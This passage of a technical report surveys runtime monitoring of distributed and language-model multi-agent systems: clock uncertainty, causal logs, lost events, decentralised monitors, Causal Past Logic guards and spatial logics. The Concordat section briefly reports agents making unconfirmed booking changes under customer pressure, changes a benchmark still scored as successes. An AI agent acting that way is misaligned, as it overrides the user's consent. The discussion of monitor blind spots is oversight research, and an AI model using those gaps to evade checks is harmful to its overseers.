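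The bound ε has to hold, because if a clock drifts further, the monitor will report definite violations that never happened and miss real ones. Clocks also can't show what an agent could have known. In the example with the 0.1-second bound, the Committer definitely merged a broken version, but no message about the failure had reached it.

### Exact and approximate monitors

*Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* found that, under reasonable assumptions, detecting a predicate with imperfect clocks takes less computation than detecting it with causal order alone. Later methods check richer rules. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (Ganguly and Bonakdarpour, 2023) uses Lola, a language in which equations compute output streams from input streams. For example, an equation might add two sensor readings at every time step. Because the clocks are imperfect,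 the result is a set of possible values. If one reading may be 3 or 5 and the other 1 or 3, their sum may be 4, 6 or 8.

The method finds these values with an SMT solver, a program that looks for a solution to a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The constraints require a sequence of consistent cuts in which each cut contains the previous one and every event falls within its possible times. The solver finds one such sequence and the value it produces. The monitor then excludes that value and runs the solver again, until no new values remain. Several monitors can also divide the work and exchange partly solved equations.

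In tests on synthetic data, the run time grew exponentially with the clock bound and with the number of streams. Ganguly and Bonakdarpour also tested their monitor on data from water treatment, power and gas systems and from air traffic. It missed no attack on the industrial systems but raised false alarms, which became rarer as the clock bound shrank. This is expected of a monitor that reports possible violations. Air traffic produced fewer false alarms because controllers keep aircraft further apart than the required minimum, so small timing errors rarely mattered.

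Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony*, avoid most of the search. Their method treats each observation as a signal that keeps its value until it changes, such as "version 7 is clean". Each change may have happened up to ε before or after its timestamp. The method proceeds in four steps:

1. It divides time into segments at the points where these periods of uncertainty begin and end.
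2. For each signal and segment, it lists the possible sequences of values. If a change from 0 to 1 may or may not fall within the segment, the list is 0, 01 and 1.
3. It combines the signals within each segment in every possible alignment and evaluates the formula from its smallest parts upwards.
4. It reports "satisfied" or "violated" if all the remaining possibilities agree, and "inconclusive" if they don't.

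The method is fast because it treats the segments mostly separately, but this means it also considers impossible histories. The same change can appear in two segments, so a signal that rose and fell once may seem to have done so twice. The method still considers every possible history, so a "satisfied" or "violated" verdict is always correct, but more verdicts are inconclusive.

An extended version of the paper compares this monitor with an exact one based on an SMT solver. On random traces, the approximate monitor was 2,320 to 397,000 times faster wherever the exact monitor finished in time, and took less than 1.4 milliseconds on average in every configuration. Its accuracy depended on the rule. For rules without time limits, it was inconclusive in some of the cases that the exact monitor could decide, up to 43% of them in a single configuration. Many traces were easy because the values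 at the start or end already decided the verdict. On the harder ones, the rate was about 50%.

The approximate monitor did worst on response rules with a deadline, which have the same form as Rule 2. With a deadline of one time unit, it was inconclusive on 69% of the violations that the exact monitor found, and with a deadline of two, on 75%. But the clock bounds in these tests went up to eight units, far longer than the deadlines. Rule 2 allows 60 minutes, so clocks that differ by a second would rarely cause this problem.

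The exact monitor can also take over whenever the approximate one is inconclusive. This gives the same verdicts as the exact monitor alone, but it reduced the estimated total time by only 21%, because the third of the traces on which the approximate monitor was inconclusive had taken up 79% of the exact monitor's time.

The extended version also monitors past-time formulas online. It waits until no later event can affect a period, so each verdict lags behind by at least ε. If ε is half a second, a monitor for Rule 1 can't give a final verdict on a merge until at least half a second later. The average time per batch of events stayed below 2 milliseconds and hardly grew with the length of the trace.

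*Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (Koll and Abbas, 2026) presents an offline monitor that approximates the set of all moments at which a formula could have been true, rather than returning only a verdict. This helps with debugging. Koll and Abbas tested the monitor with up to 50 agents. They restrict the use of "and" in formulas to keep the computation manageable. For example, "the failure came before the merge" and "the merge came before the failure" may each be possible, but no single history satisfies both. A monitor that allowed "and" everywhere would have to track which histories make each part true.

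None of these three methods uses messages to order events. Also using the messages between language-model agents would rule out more possible orders, including some for events that are very close in time.

### What agent logs record about order

Current protocols and tracing tools record parts of the causal order. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for observing multi-agent systems, logs when agents start and finish, their model calls and their tool use, along with agent identifiers that a monitor can use to group events by agent. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, note that A2A messages use the JSON-RPC format, in which a response repeats the identifier of its request, so a monitor can match the two. OpenTelemetry, a widely used tracing standard, records each operation as a "span" with a start time, an end time and usually the identifier of the parent span it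 belongs to.

| Record | Order it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | The request came before its response. | the order of different requests |
| Task identifier and state | A task was submitted before it was completed. | what the other agent did in between |
| Parent span | The parent operation started before the child. | the order of two children that ran at the same time |
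| Timestamps | Events at least ε apart are in order. | closer events, and the value of ε |

Ferrando concludes that protocol identifiers can connect remote events to a local task but can't reconstruct a global causal order. This matters for Rule 1 because the TestRunner's failure and the Committer's merge may belong to different tasks under the same parent, and then the log can order them only by timestamp. Whoever builds the log can recover much of the missing order by giving each message an identifier and recording that identifier when the message is sent and when it is received. They should also record how far the clocks can differ, since timestamps alone don't show it.

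### Steps that take seconds or minutes

Tool calls often last much longer than any plausible clock error. Palumbo and colleagues therefore record a call and its result as separate events. Suppose a test run of version 7 starts at 14:00 and returns a failure at 14:12, and the Committer merges the version at 14:05. If "failed" becomes true when the result arrives, the merge obeys Rule 1. But the broken test may have crashed at 14:03, before the merge. Perfect clocks wouldn't reveal this, because the log only records when the run started and ended.

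In general, one operation certainly came before another only if it ended before the other began. If they overlap, the order of their effects is unknown. For example, if a failure arrives during a merge that takes four seconds, it is unclear whether the merge took effect before or after the failure. The code repository's record of when the merge took effect would settle that case.

Another solution is to make the overlap itself a violation:

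always, for every version v and test run r: merge(v) → not (not finished(r) since started(r, v))

This forbids merging a version while any test run on it is unfinished, so it no longer matters when the test failed within the run. The disadvantage is that every merge has to wait for the longest check. (Requests that arrive at the same moment cause a separate problem for monitors that block actions.)

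A failure report that arrives while the Committer's model is already generating a merge call isn't part of the model's input, so it can't have influenced that call. If the log recorded only when the Committer's runtime received the report, the Committer would appear to have ignored it. The log should therefore record which messages each model call had as input.

### Lost and sampled events

So far we have assumed that every event eventually reaches the log. If events can get lost, an agent that did nothing looks the same as an agent whose reports never arrived. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* that if a violation requires events from at least two agents and someone can suppress messages, no monitor can always give a correct, definite answer by a deadline.

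The proof compares two runs. In one, all the events that make up the violation occur, but the report of one event is lost. In the other, that event never occurs. The monitor receives the same reports in both runs, so it has to give the same answer, and any definite answer is wrong in one of them. A monitor that must answer on time and never be wrong therefore has to be able to answer "unknown".

The theorem covers violations that further events can't undo. A limit on starts, like Rule 3, is a simple case because 51 logged starts within an hour break the rule whatever else is missing from the log. Rule 1 is harder because a missing event can undo an apparent violation. If the log shows a pass, a failure and a merge, a second pass may have been lost between the failure and the merge, which would make the merge legitimate.

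Kekatos and colleagues detect missing events in two ways. Each agent numbers its events, so a log with numbers 7 and 9 shows that number 8 is missing. Numbering can't reveal the loss of an agent's latest event, because no higher number follows it, so each agent also sends a regular beacon with its highest number so far and the current time. If the beacon doesn't arrive, the monitor marks that agent's events as unavailable. It reports "no violation" only up to the time when its record of any agent's events first becomes incomplete.

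A small test of event numbering and timeouts used a swarm of four drones, with a language model as the planner. At nine checks, a rule across several drones was broken. Monitors that each saw only one drone wrongly reported no violation at all nine. A central monitor without numbering or timeouts did so at three, and one with both never did. The two mechanisms handled different failures. Without numbering, the monitor missed a violation after a dropped event, and without timeouts it missed two when a drone was jammed.

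In a further experiment with partly simulated communication, the beacons accounted for only 24 of the 364 bytes that each drone sent per time window. Without them, the monitor wrongly reported "no violation" in 25 of 72 checks. When the drones kept the beacons but sent only every second or every fourth event, the monitor made no such errors, but it returned "unknown" in all 69 checks and was therefore useless for this rule.

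For language-model agents, each agent's runtime should number its events, because the proofs assume that nobody forges or alters events. A shared collector shouldn't assign the numbers, because if it crashes and loses both its stored events and its numbering, the remaining log may look complete. The log also needs an entry whenever an agent joins or leaves the deployment, since a monitor can't otherwise tell an agent that has left from one whose messages are being blocked.

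Tracing systems often sample events to save storage. If a log keeps a random quarter of all events, it will miss a given test failure three times out of four. Keeping or dropping all the events about a version together is better, because the monitor can then check Rule 1 fully on the versions that remain. Checking Rule 3 requires every machine start event. These are few and short, so the log should keep them all even if it samples everything else.

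## Monitors that run beside each agent

The previous section assumed that one monitor can collect every agent's events. But an outside vendor may refuse to share its agent's full log, and a log may contain passwords or customer data that should not leave the agent's own computer. Dorosty, Faghih and Khamespanah (2019) point out in *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* that a central monitor can also become congested, because all messages go to one process, and that monitoring stops if that process fails. If the central monitor has to approve actions, each approval also has to travel over the network.

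The alternative is to attach a monitor to each agent's runtime. This is enough to check rules about a single agent. To check rules that connect agents, the monitors have to share information, and the main designs differ in what they share.

### Passing on the unfinished formula

In *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (2011), Bauer and Falcone distribute progression over several monitors. Progression rewrites the formula after each event. Bauer and Falcone had in mind systems such as cars, where components share a network that must stay free for critical messages.

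Ordinary progression treats a proposition as false if the event doesn't contain it. A monitor beside one agent can't do this, because its events never contain propositions about other agents, even true ones. Bauer and Falcone's monitor therefore inserts truth values only for its own agent's propositions. It replaces any other proposition p with "previously p", for a monitor that can observe p to evaluate at the next step. If the remaining formula contains any "previously" terms, the monitor sends the whole formula to a monitor that can evaluate the oldest one, and keeps only a placeholder. The receiving monitor joins the formula to its own with "and". Each monitor also stores its agent's most recent events so that it can evaluate "previously" terms about them.

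Take the rule that the Committer may not deploy code while the TestRunner is changing the database, and call it φ:

φ = always not (deploying and changing)

The Committer's monitor observes only "deploying", and the TestRunner's monitor observes only "changing". Suppose the Committer deploys during steps 1 and 2, and the TestRunner changes the database during step 2.

| Step | True propositions | Committer's monitor | TestRunner's monitor |
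|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deploying | It obtains "not previously changing, and φ" and sends this to the other monitor. | It obtains φ and sends nothing. |
| 2 | deploying, changing | It has only the placeholder. | "Changing" was false at step 1, so the open question is settled. For step 2 it obtains "not previously deploying, and φ" and sends this back. |
| 3 | none | "Deploying" was true at step 2, so the formula becomes false. The verdict is "violated". | It has only the placeholder. |

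At step 1 the TestRunner's monitor can check the rule on its own, because the rule holds whatever the Committer does as long as nobody is changing the database. The monitors detect the violation one step late and send two messages. A central monitor that received one message from each agent at each step would have needed four.

Bauer and Falcone prove that the local monitors never give a wrong final verdict and eventually reach every verdict a central monitor would. With n monitors, the verdict comes at most n steps later than a central monitor's, and each monitor stores at most its agent's last n events.

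These guarantees assume a global clock. All monitors must agree on the current step number, and every message must arrive by the next step. Engineers can build a car's network this way, but language-model agents have no common steps. An operator could divide time into one-second rounds and record which propositions were true in each round. Four monitors would then be at most four seconds late. However, the rounds would erase the order of events within a second, and any message that took longer than a second would void the guarantee.

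### Fewer messages, but larger ones

Bauer and Falcone simulated three components and compared their local monitors with a central one. On random formulas, the local monitors sent about a quarter as many messages and needed traces that were 5% to 19% longer to reach a verdict. On common specification patterns, they sent 4% to 22% as many messages and needed traces less than 1% longer.

This comparison favours the local monitors in two ways. The central monitor received a message from every component at every step, even if nothing had changed. Counting messages also ignores their length, and a message that contains a formula can be long.

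*Efficient LTL Decentralized Monitoring Framework Using Formula Simplification Table* (2018) compared an improved version of Bauer and Falcone's tool with monitors that pass on truth values instead of formulas. The numbers of messages were similar, but the formulas took 2 to 20 times as many bits in total. For response patterns, the formulas took an average of 22,000 bits in 425 messages, while the truth values took 1,211 bits in 515 messages.

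Dorosty and colleagues used a stricter baseline, in which components contact the central monitor only when their state changes. Their local monitors still share a clock, but messages may take any finite time to arrive and events don't have to occur in fixed steps. Each monitor tracks the current state of the rule's automaton. It passes on a query about a joint condition only when its own agent's part of that condition holds, so the Committer's monitor wouldn't pass on a query about the database unless the Committer was deploying.

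Dorosty and colleagues' method needed 2 to 31 times fewer messages on average than the central monitor, depending on the rule. In some runs, though, the central monitor needed less than half as many. The rule in those runs required a leading drone to reach its destination and wait there for ten others. Many different conditions could change the state of that rule's automaton, and each required its own queries.

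In *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications*, El-Hokayem and Falcone (2018) simulated a central monitor, a travelling monitor like Bauer and Falcone's, and a tree of monitors that each evaluate one part of the formula. With six components, the travelling monitor sent about one message every two steps, while the central design used about seven per step. But the travelling monitor's messages were so large that the two designs transferred similar amounts of data on average, and its data transfer varied far more between runs. The tree transferred roughly half as much data as the central design.

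The tree works well only if the formula is divided well. On rules for a real user-interface program, a poor division delayed information by an average of 134 steps for one rule and 117 for another. Dividing a formula can even prevent a verdict. For example, "The tests pass infinitely often, and they do not pass infinitely often" is a contradiction, so a single monitor can report a violation immediately. But if two monitors each receive one half, neither ever reaches a verdict.

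### What an agent could know

Bauer and Falcone's monitors determine what happened at each step, whereas Bollig's Causal Past Logic (CPL) describes what an agent could know when it makes a decision. A CPL formula serves as a guard in a workflow. The one agent that owns the guard evaluates it at the decision point, and the result selects the next branch. CPL adapts PT-DTL, which Sen, Vardhan and colleagues published in 2004 for ordinary distributed programs.

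"Previously" and "since" refer to a single agent's own history in CPL. Two further operators give access to another agent A:

- @A(p) holds if p is true at A's latest visible event, meaning the latest one that comes before the current event in the causal order.
- @A.x is the value of the variable x at that event.

The part of Bollig's merge guard that corresponds to Rule 1 is:

@TestRunner.version = version and @TestRunner((not failed and not pending) since passed)

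The first condition makes sure the visible test status belongs to the proposed version. The status becomes "pending" when the TestRunner starts on a new version, so an old pass doesn't carry over. This works only if the TestRunner handles one version at a time, so simultaneous reviews need separate TestRunners or separate records for each version.

If no event of A is visible, @A(p) is false, so negating it carelessly is dangerous. For example, "not @Security(critical)" is true if the Committer has seen no event from the Security agent, so a guard with only that condition would allow an unreviewed merge. Bollig's full guard avoids this by requiring that the Security agent has cleared the version.

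### Updating the vector clocks

Each agent's monitor has a vector clock, which is a list with one counter per agent. The counter for agent B records how many of B's events are visible. The monitor also has a table with a row for each agent, which contains the truth values of all subformulas at that agent's latest visible event and the variables that guards on other agents need. At each event, the monitor works as follows:

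1. If the event is the receipt of a message, it compares the message's clock with its own. Wherever the message has a higher counter, it copies that counter and the corresponding row.
2. It adds 1 to its own agent's counter.
3. It updates its agent's variables and computes all subformulas, using the usual recurrence for "since".
4. If the event is the sending of a message, it attaches its clock and table.

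The monitors send no messages of their own, because the messages that the agents already exchange carry this information. In the following run, each clock has entries for the TestRunner, the Orchestrator and the Committer, in that order. "Clean" stands for "(not failed and not pending) since passed".

| Event | Clock afterwards | TestRunner's status as visible to the acting agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The TestRunner records a pass for version 7 | 1, 0, 0 | clean |
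| 2. The TestRunner tells the Orchestrator | 2, 0, 0 | clean |
| 3. The Orchestrator receives the message | 2, 1, 0 | clean |
| 4. The Orchestrator proposes the merge | 2, 2, 0 | clean |
| 5. The TestRunner records a failure in a longer check | 3, 0, 0 | not clean |
| 6. The TestRunner sends the Committer a failure report | 4, 0, 0 | not clean |
| 7. The Committer receives the proposal | 2, 2, 1 | clean |
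| 8. The Committer evaluates the guard | 2, 2, 2 | clean, merge allowed |
| 9. The Committer receives the failure report | 4, 2, 3 | not clean |

The Committer receives the passing result through the Orchestrator, not directly from the TestRunner. At event 8, the failure report is still in transit. The Committer's counter for the TestRunner is 2, so the guard uses the status from before the failure and allows the merge. A monitor with the complete log would block the merge, because the failure at event 5 comes before the decision at event 8.

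Both monitors are correct, but CPL is better for judging an agent's decision, while the complete log is better for judging the state of the code. Rule 1, as originally worded, requires that the tests have not failed, whether or not the Committer has heard about a failure. By that standard the merge is a violation, but the Committer could not have avoided it with the information it had. A real central monitor has the same problem until the failure reaches its log. The Committer could ask the TestRunner for its current status just before merging. This would shorten the period in which it can miss a failure but not eliminate it, since a check can fail after the TestRunner has replied.

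### The proof and the measurements

Bollig proves that the local computation always agrees with the logic's definition. For every execution M, every event e and every monitored formula φ, once the monitor has processed e:

computed value of φ at e = 1 if and only if M, e ⊨ φ

By definition, the right-hand side means that φ holds at e. The proof goes through the events one by one and shows that the clock and table stay accurate. The difficult case is the receipt of a message. The events of agent B visible to the receiver form an initial segment of B's history, and so do those visible to the sender. Their union is the longer segment, so copying the row with the higher counter is correct. For the same reason, a message that arrives late can't overwrite newer information.

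Bollig also checked the theorem in Lean, including the definitions, the update and the evaluation of formulas. The Lean proof does not cover the finite tables, the executable evaluation or the memory bounds, so it does not verify the Python program. The theorem assumes that the attached clocks and tables arrive unaltered.

The measured costs were low:

| Workload | Time to process a received message | Monitor data per message |
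|---|---|---|
| Full code-review guard, 4 agents | 0.072 ms | 1.2 KB |
| 16 conditions, 2 agents | 0.154 ms | 1.1 KB |
| 16 conditions, 32 agents | 0.557 ms | 17.0 KB |
| 128 conditions on 128 variables, 8 agents | 2.903 ms | 58.0 KB |

For the code-review guard, events other than receipts took 0.05 to 0.07 ms. These times exclude encoding and transmitting the data, but they are tiny compared with a model call, which takes seconds. The amount of data could matter more, because each message contains a row for every agent. At the same rate of growth, 100 agents would attach about 53 KB to every message. Leaving out agents that no guard mentions would reduce this. The tables also affect privacy, because they spread truth values and selected variables to agents that may not need them.

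Bollig tested whether a coding agent could write such guards. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, wrote each of two workflows three times from a short description. The first needed a guard that read a coin toss stored three agents away, and all three attempts were correct. In the second, a pass remained valid until a failure cancelled it. All three final guards gave the right result for all 27 possible histories of three status updates.

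In one attempt at the second task, the agent first put "since" outside the @ operator, and tests it had written exposed the mistake. In that position, "since" checks the history of the agent making the decision, here the Committer. Suppose the TestRunner's status goes from "passed" to "failed" to "checking", but messages reach the Committer only after the first and third statuses. The Committer never receives the "failed" status, so the misplaced guard would still allow the merge. With "since" inside the operator, the TestRunner's own monitor records the failure, and the message sent after "checking" passes on the result. The trial did not test whether the agent could match a test result to the right version, which Rule 1 also requires.

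CPL can't express time limits, such as the deadline in Rule 2. For Rule 3, a guard could add up the machine counts it has from each agent, but those counts may be out of date. If 49 machines have started within the hour and two agents each start another at the same moment, both guards can allow it.

### Deriving local monitors from a protocol

Another approach starts with the conversation as a whole. Someone writes a global protocol that specifies which agent sends what to whom, and in what order. Projection then derives a local automaton for each agent, keeping only the steps in which that agent takes part. A simple code-review protocol could be:

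1. The Orchestrator sends a version to the TestRunner.
2. The TestRunner replies "passed" or "failed".
3. After "passed", the Orchestrator proposes the merge to the Committer. After "failed", the conversation ends.

The TestRunner's automaton has three states: waiting for a version, testing, and finished. The monitor raises an alarm if the TestRunner reports a result before receiving a version, or if it sends the Committer a merge proposal. It can check both using only the TestRunner's own messages.

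Monitoring each agent separately predates language-model agents. Bollig cites Singh's 2003 work, which attached temporal guards to events in multi-agent workflows, and a later Python tool that monitored each participant's side of a conversation. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) cites an earlier distributed monitor for agents on JADE, a software platform for multi-agent systems.

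The usual theory behind such protocols is multiparty session types, which treats a participant's part in a conversation as a type that a program can be checked against. Projection can fail, however, because the standard theory requires agents that aren't involved in a choice to behave consistently in all its branches. In the protocol above, the Committer receives nothing after a failed test, so it can't determine whether to keep waiting.

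*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) avoids this requirement in ZipperGen, the framework that CPL extends. Every choice has an owner, and the projection adds control messages that carry the result to the other agents. Such messages are necessary in general. Suppose one agent keeps tossing a coin until it lands tails, and another must take one step for each heads. The second agent can't know when to stop unless it receives a signal.

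ZipperGen generates each agent's coordination program instead of checking an existing one. It treats model calls, tool calls and human decisions as steps with unpredictable results. Bollig and colleagues prove, with a check in Lean, that the generated programs can't deadlock, meaning that the agents never all wait for each other forever. If the workflow puts a person's approval before an action, the generated programs preserve that order. This also holds for a workflow that a language model writes during operation, if it is well-formed. The proof doesn't show that a model's answer is right, and it can't cover agents that communicate outside the framework, for example through a shared file.

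*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) applies a protocol to a single agent and, in each state, offers the model only the tools allowed there. The test used 50 airline customer-service tasks in which the agent needed an explicit "yes" before changing a booking and simulated customers pressed it to skip that step. Without Concordat, an agent based on GPT-4.1 made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks, and one based on Claude Haiku 5.5 made them in 29 of 128 runs. With Concordat, neither agent made any, and task success did not differ significantly.

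The count of zero violations follows from the design, because the same search for a word such as "yes" both unlocked the tools and counted the violations. That search would also accept "yes, but not that one". How often the unrestricted agents broke the rule is more informative. In one set of runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, they made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of them because it checked only the final bookings and the information the customer received. Sikaroudi leaves projecting a protocol for several agents to future work.

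Protocols suit rules about the order of messages between fixed roles, but they are awkward for Rule 1. The three-step protocol allows only one test report, so the TestRunner would have to finish its longer check before replying. If the protocol allowed later reports, a failure report and the merge proposal could be in transit at the same time, and the protocol's author would have to decide what the Committer should do in that case.

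### Monitors that crash or disagree

Splitting the monitor removes the single point of failure, but the local monitors can fail too. In the deployment example, the Committer's monitor holds only a placeholder after step 1. If the TestRunner's monitor crashed at that point, the formula would be lost. With CPL, the Committer would keep the TestRunner's last visible status. If that status was "clean", the guard would still allow merges of that version, even if the TestRunner had crashed during a later check.

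One remedy is to have several monitors check the same rule. But a monitor can't wait for messages from all the others, because a silent one may have crashed rather than just be slow. Each monitor therefore reports a verdict based on what it has received so far, and the verdicts may differ. Together, they must show whether the rule was broken, which isn't always possible if each monitor has only two verdicts to choose from.

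*Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025) reviews results on how many different answers monitors need to be able to give. Each rule has an alternation number k, which is roughly how often the correct answer can switch between yes and no as more observations are added. For example, if the rule is that exactly one agent must hold permission to merge, the answer can switch from no to yes when the first holder is observed, and back to no when a second is. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers showed that k + 1 different answers are enough if the system stands still while the monitors examine it. Later work with Bonakdarpour and others showed that 2k + 4 are enough if the system changes but waits after each change until the monitors have finished. For a rule whose answer can switch twice, as in the example, that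 means three answers in the first case and eight in the second.

Agents don't normally wait for their monitors. Castañeda and Rodríguez prove that, in a system that keeps running, monitors that may crash and face unbounded delays can only decide rules that don't depend on the real-time order of events on different agents. Allowing the monitors any number of extra possible answers doesn't let them decide the other rules. Rule 1 is one of those other rules if it refers to whether a failure happened before a merge in real time. Bollig's guard avoids the problem by referring only to visible events.

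Castañeda and Rodríguez propose a partial solution. The monitored system timestamps its responses, and a monitor may report a violation in a correct run if it can prove that the same system could also produce an incorrect one. This works for some important ordering rules, but not all. It would be reasonable for finding software faults, but less so for deciding whether an agent broke a rule on a particular occasion.

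### Choosing where to put the monitor

| Design | Main assumptions | Traffic | Delay | Rules it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central monitor | Every agent may send its events to one place, which stays available. | up to one message per event | one transmission, plus any wait to establish the order | all rules in this report so far, including deadlines and counts |
| Decentralised progression | There is a global clock, and messages arrive by the next step. | few messages, but they can be large | up to n steps with n monitors | LTL without data |
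| Causal Past Logic | The set of agents is fixed, and their messages carry the monitor's data. | no extra messages; the data grows with the number of agents | none for the local answer, but it may rest on old information | past-time rules about visible events, with selected variables |
| Projected protocol | The roles are fixed, and the agents communicate only through monitored channels. | none for local checks; ZipperGen adds control messages | none for local checks | order and type of messages |

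A deployment can combine these designs. Kekatos and colleagues use local monitors to check rules that concern a single node, and coordinators to collect the events for rules that span several nodes. A coordinator writes each event to durable storage before acknowledging receipt, so a crash doesn't erase acknowledged events.

In the code-review deployment, the Committer's monitor can check Rule 1 with a CPL guard. The Orchestrator's monitor can check Rule 2 with its own clock, since the Orchestrator receives the critical reports and sends the acknowledgements. The hour would start when a report arrives, so a lost report would never start it unless the monitor also detects missing messages. Rule 3 still needs one central count, but the agents only have to send it a short message each time they start a machine.

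## Rules about place and connection

Rules 1 to 3 concern the order, timing and number of events. Other rules concern where something is or what it is connected to, such as a rule that no password may have a route to a public web page. Engineers who monitor drones, vehicles and sensor networks developed logics for rules of this kind.

### Signals and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies temporal operators to quantities that vary over time, such as speed or temperature. Its basic propositions compare a signal with a threshold, and its operators can have time limits, as in metric temporal logic. Besides a verdict, STL can produce a number called robustness, which measures how far the signal is from changing the verdict. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the usual rules for propositions and for "not", "and" and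 "or". The temporal operators follow the same pattern:

- The robustness of "x ≥ c" is x − c, and that of "x ≤ c" is c − x.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that a signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative.

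Visconti, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals*, use an example from air pollution. The Italian region of Lombardy has to act when nitrogen dioxide stays above 400 micrograms per cubic metre for more than three hours. The matching formula is "eventually within 3 hours, the level is below 400". Suppose a station reports these values:

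| Hour | Level | Robustness of "below 400" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 430 | −30 |
| 1 | 420 | −20 |
| 2 | 390 | 10 |
| 3 | 410 | −10 |

The largest value is 10, so the formula holds at hour 0 with robustness 10. The verdict is correct as long as every reading is off by less than 10. The stricter formula "always below 400" would have a robustness of −30.

Robustness can understate the safety margin but not overstate it, according to *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016). For example, "the temperature is above 20°C or below 25°C" is true at every temperature, but at 22°C its robustness is only 3.

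### Reach and escape

Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring Mobile and Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, extended STL to the Spatio-Temporal Reach and Escape Logic (STREL). STREL represents space as a graph whose nodes are locations and whose edges have weights, such as distances in metres. The graph can change from one moment to the next, for example because devices move. A formula is true or false at a particular location and time, and two operators refer to other locations:

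- "p reach q" holds at a location if a route leads from there to a location where q holds, and p holds at every location on the route before that one. The formula can limit the length of the route.
- "escape p" holds at a location if a route leads far enough away through locations where p holds, including the first and last. "Far enough" refers to the shortest distance between the two ends, so a long route that circles back to a neighbour doesn't count.

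The length of a route can be the sum of its weights or the number of its edges, called hops. "Somewhere within 10 km p" is short for "true reach p" with that limit, and "everywhere within 10 km p" means that p holds at every location in that range. Since a single pollution sensor may be faulty, Visconti and colleagues also consider the rule "somewhere within 10 km, the level is below 400", which fails only when every station in that range reports a level of 400 or more.

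Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2021), in *MoonLight*, use a wireless network with one coordinator, several routers and many end devices. Routers pass on messages from other devices, but end devices can't. The following formula checks whether an end device has a working connection:

end device reach within 1 hop (router reach within 5 hops coordinator)

In *A Logic for Monitoring Dynamic Networks of Spatially-Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nenzi, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) add a time limit to a similar condition, so that whenever a device loses its connection, it must regain it within a fixed period. They also note that STREL evaluates every formula from one location, so it has no general formula for "this network contains no cycle". The user has to write one formula per location and join them with "and". They accept this limit because logics that describe whole networks take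 more computation to monitor.

### The offline algorithm and MoonLight

The offline monitor of Nenzi and colleagues receives the complete trace and the graph for every moment. It works from the smallest subformulas upwards. It evaluates a temporal operator by processing each location's history separately. For a spatial operator, at each moment when a value changes, it spreads results through the graph as it was then.

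To check "router reach within 5 hops coordinator", the monitor first marks the coordinator with distance 0. It then assigns distance 1 to every router linked to the coordinator, distance 2 to every router linked to one of those, and so on up to 5. End devices stay unmarked because they aren't routers. The outer "reach" then takes one more step, from the marked nodes to the end devices next to them. To compute robustness instead of a verdict, the monitor gives each route the value of its weakest location and takes the highest of these values.

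The monitor must track more information to check "escape". It computes the shortest distance between every two locations and, separately, whether a route of permitted locations connects them. It then looks for a pair that meets both the distance and route conditions.

An older logic required a fixed graph and a separate search from each location. In STREL, each location reuses its neighbours' results, which Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues expected to later help with distributed monitoring. According to Nenzi and colleagues, the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the formula, the length of the trace and the number of edges, and with the square of the number of locations. If a network doubles in size and each node keeps the same number of links, this bound rises eightfold.

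MoonLight is a Java tool that implements the algorithm. The user writes a short script that declares the signals, the edge weights, the formulas and the kind of result, which is either a verdict or a robustness value. MoonLight returns that result for each node and time. In tests on the wireless network, the tool's developers measured these average times for verdicts at a single moment:

| Formula | 100 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
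|---|---|---|
| An end device has a connection to the coordinator through routers | 0.009 s | 0.11 s |
| A route leads at least 5 hops away through nodes with enough battery | 0.013 s | 0.86 s |
| A node with enough battery lies within a distance of 250 | 0.042 s | 16.91 s |

The last formula was slowest because it used geometric distance. With hops, the monitor only has to track a few different lengths, but with geometric distance almost every route has a different length. Distance between AI agents would mostly be measured in hops, so the faster figures are the relevant ones.

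### Online versions

Visconti and colleagues extended MoonLight with the first online monitor for STREL. It represents each uncertain value as an interval and a missing value as the interval from −∞ to +∞. Suppose the reading for hour 2 in the pollution example hasn't arrived. The robustness is then between −10 and +∞, so the verdict is unknown. When the reading of 390 arrives, the robustness becomes 10 and the formula holds. If the reading for hour 3 had been 380, the monitor could have reported "satisfied" without waiting for hour 2's reading, because the robustness would have been at least 20.

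Late readings can arrive in any order. The monitor stores its results for every subformula and recomputes only those for the period that a new reading can affect. The method assumes that every interval contains the true value, so it handles imprecise sensors but not sensors that give false readings.

In *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata*, Balakrishnan, Paul and colleagues (2025) translate STREL formulas into automata and test them on a simulated swarm of drones. Each automaton has at most two states for each combination of a location and a subformula, counting subformulas after all time limits have been written out step by step. A formula with 20 such subformulas, monitored over 100 locations, would need at most 4,000 states.

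Finding routes takes the most computation. An offline monitor already has the value of each subformula at every location when it evaluates "reach". Online, that value may depend on later events, so Balakrishnan and colleagues' monitor lists the possible routes and keeps them as candidates. If ten agents can all message each other, there are 109,601 routes from one particular agent to another that visit no agent twice. Many agent rules don't require this list. If the condition inside "reach" concerns only the present and the past, the monitor can spread marks through the current graph at each event, as the offline algorithm does.

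### What plays the part of space for AI agents

Language-model agents have no meaningful position, but they do have connections. At least three graphs are useful:

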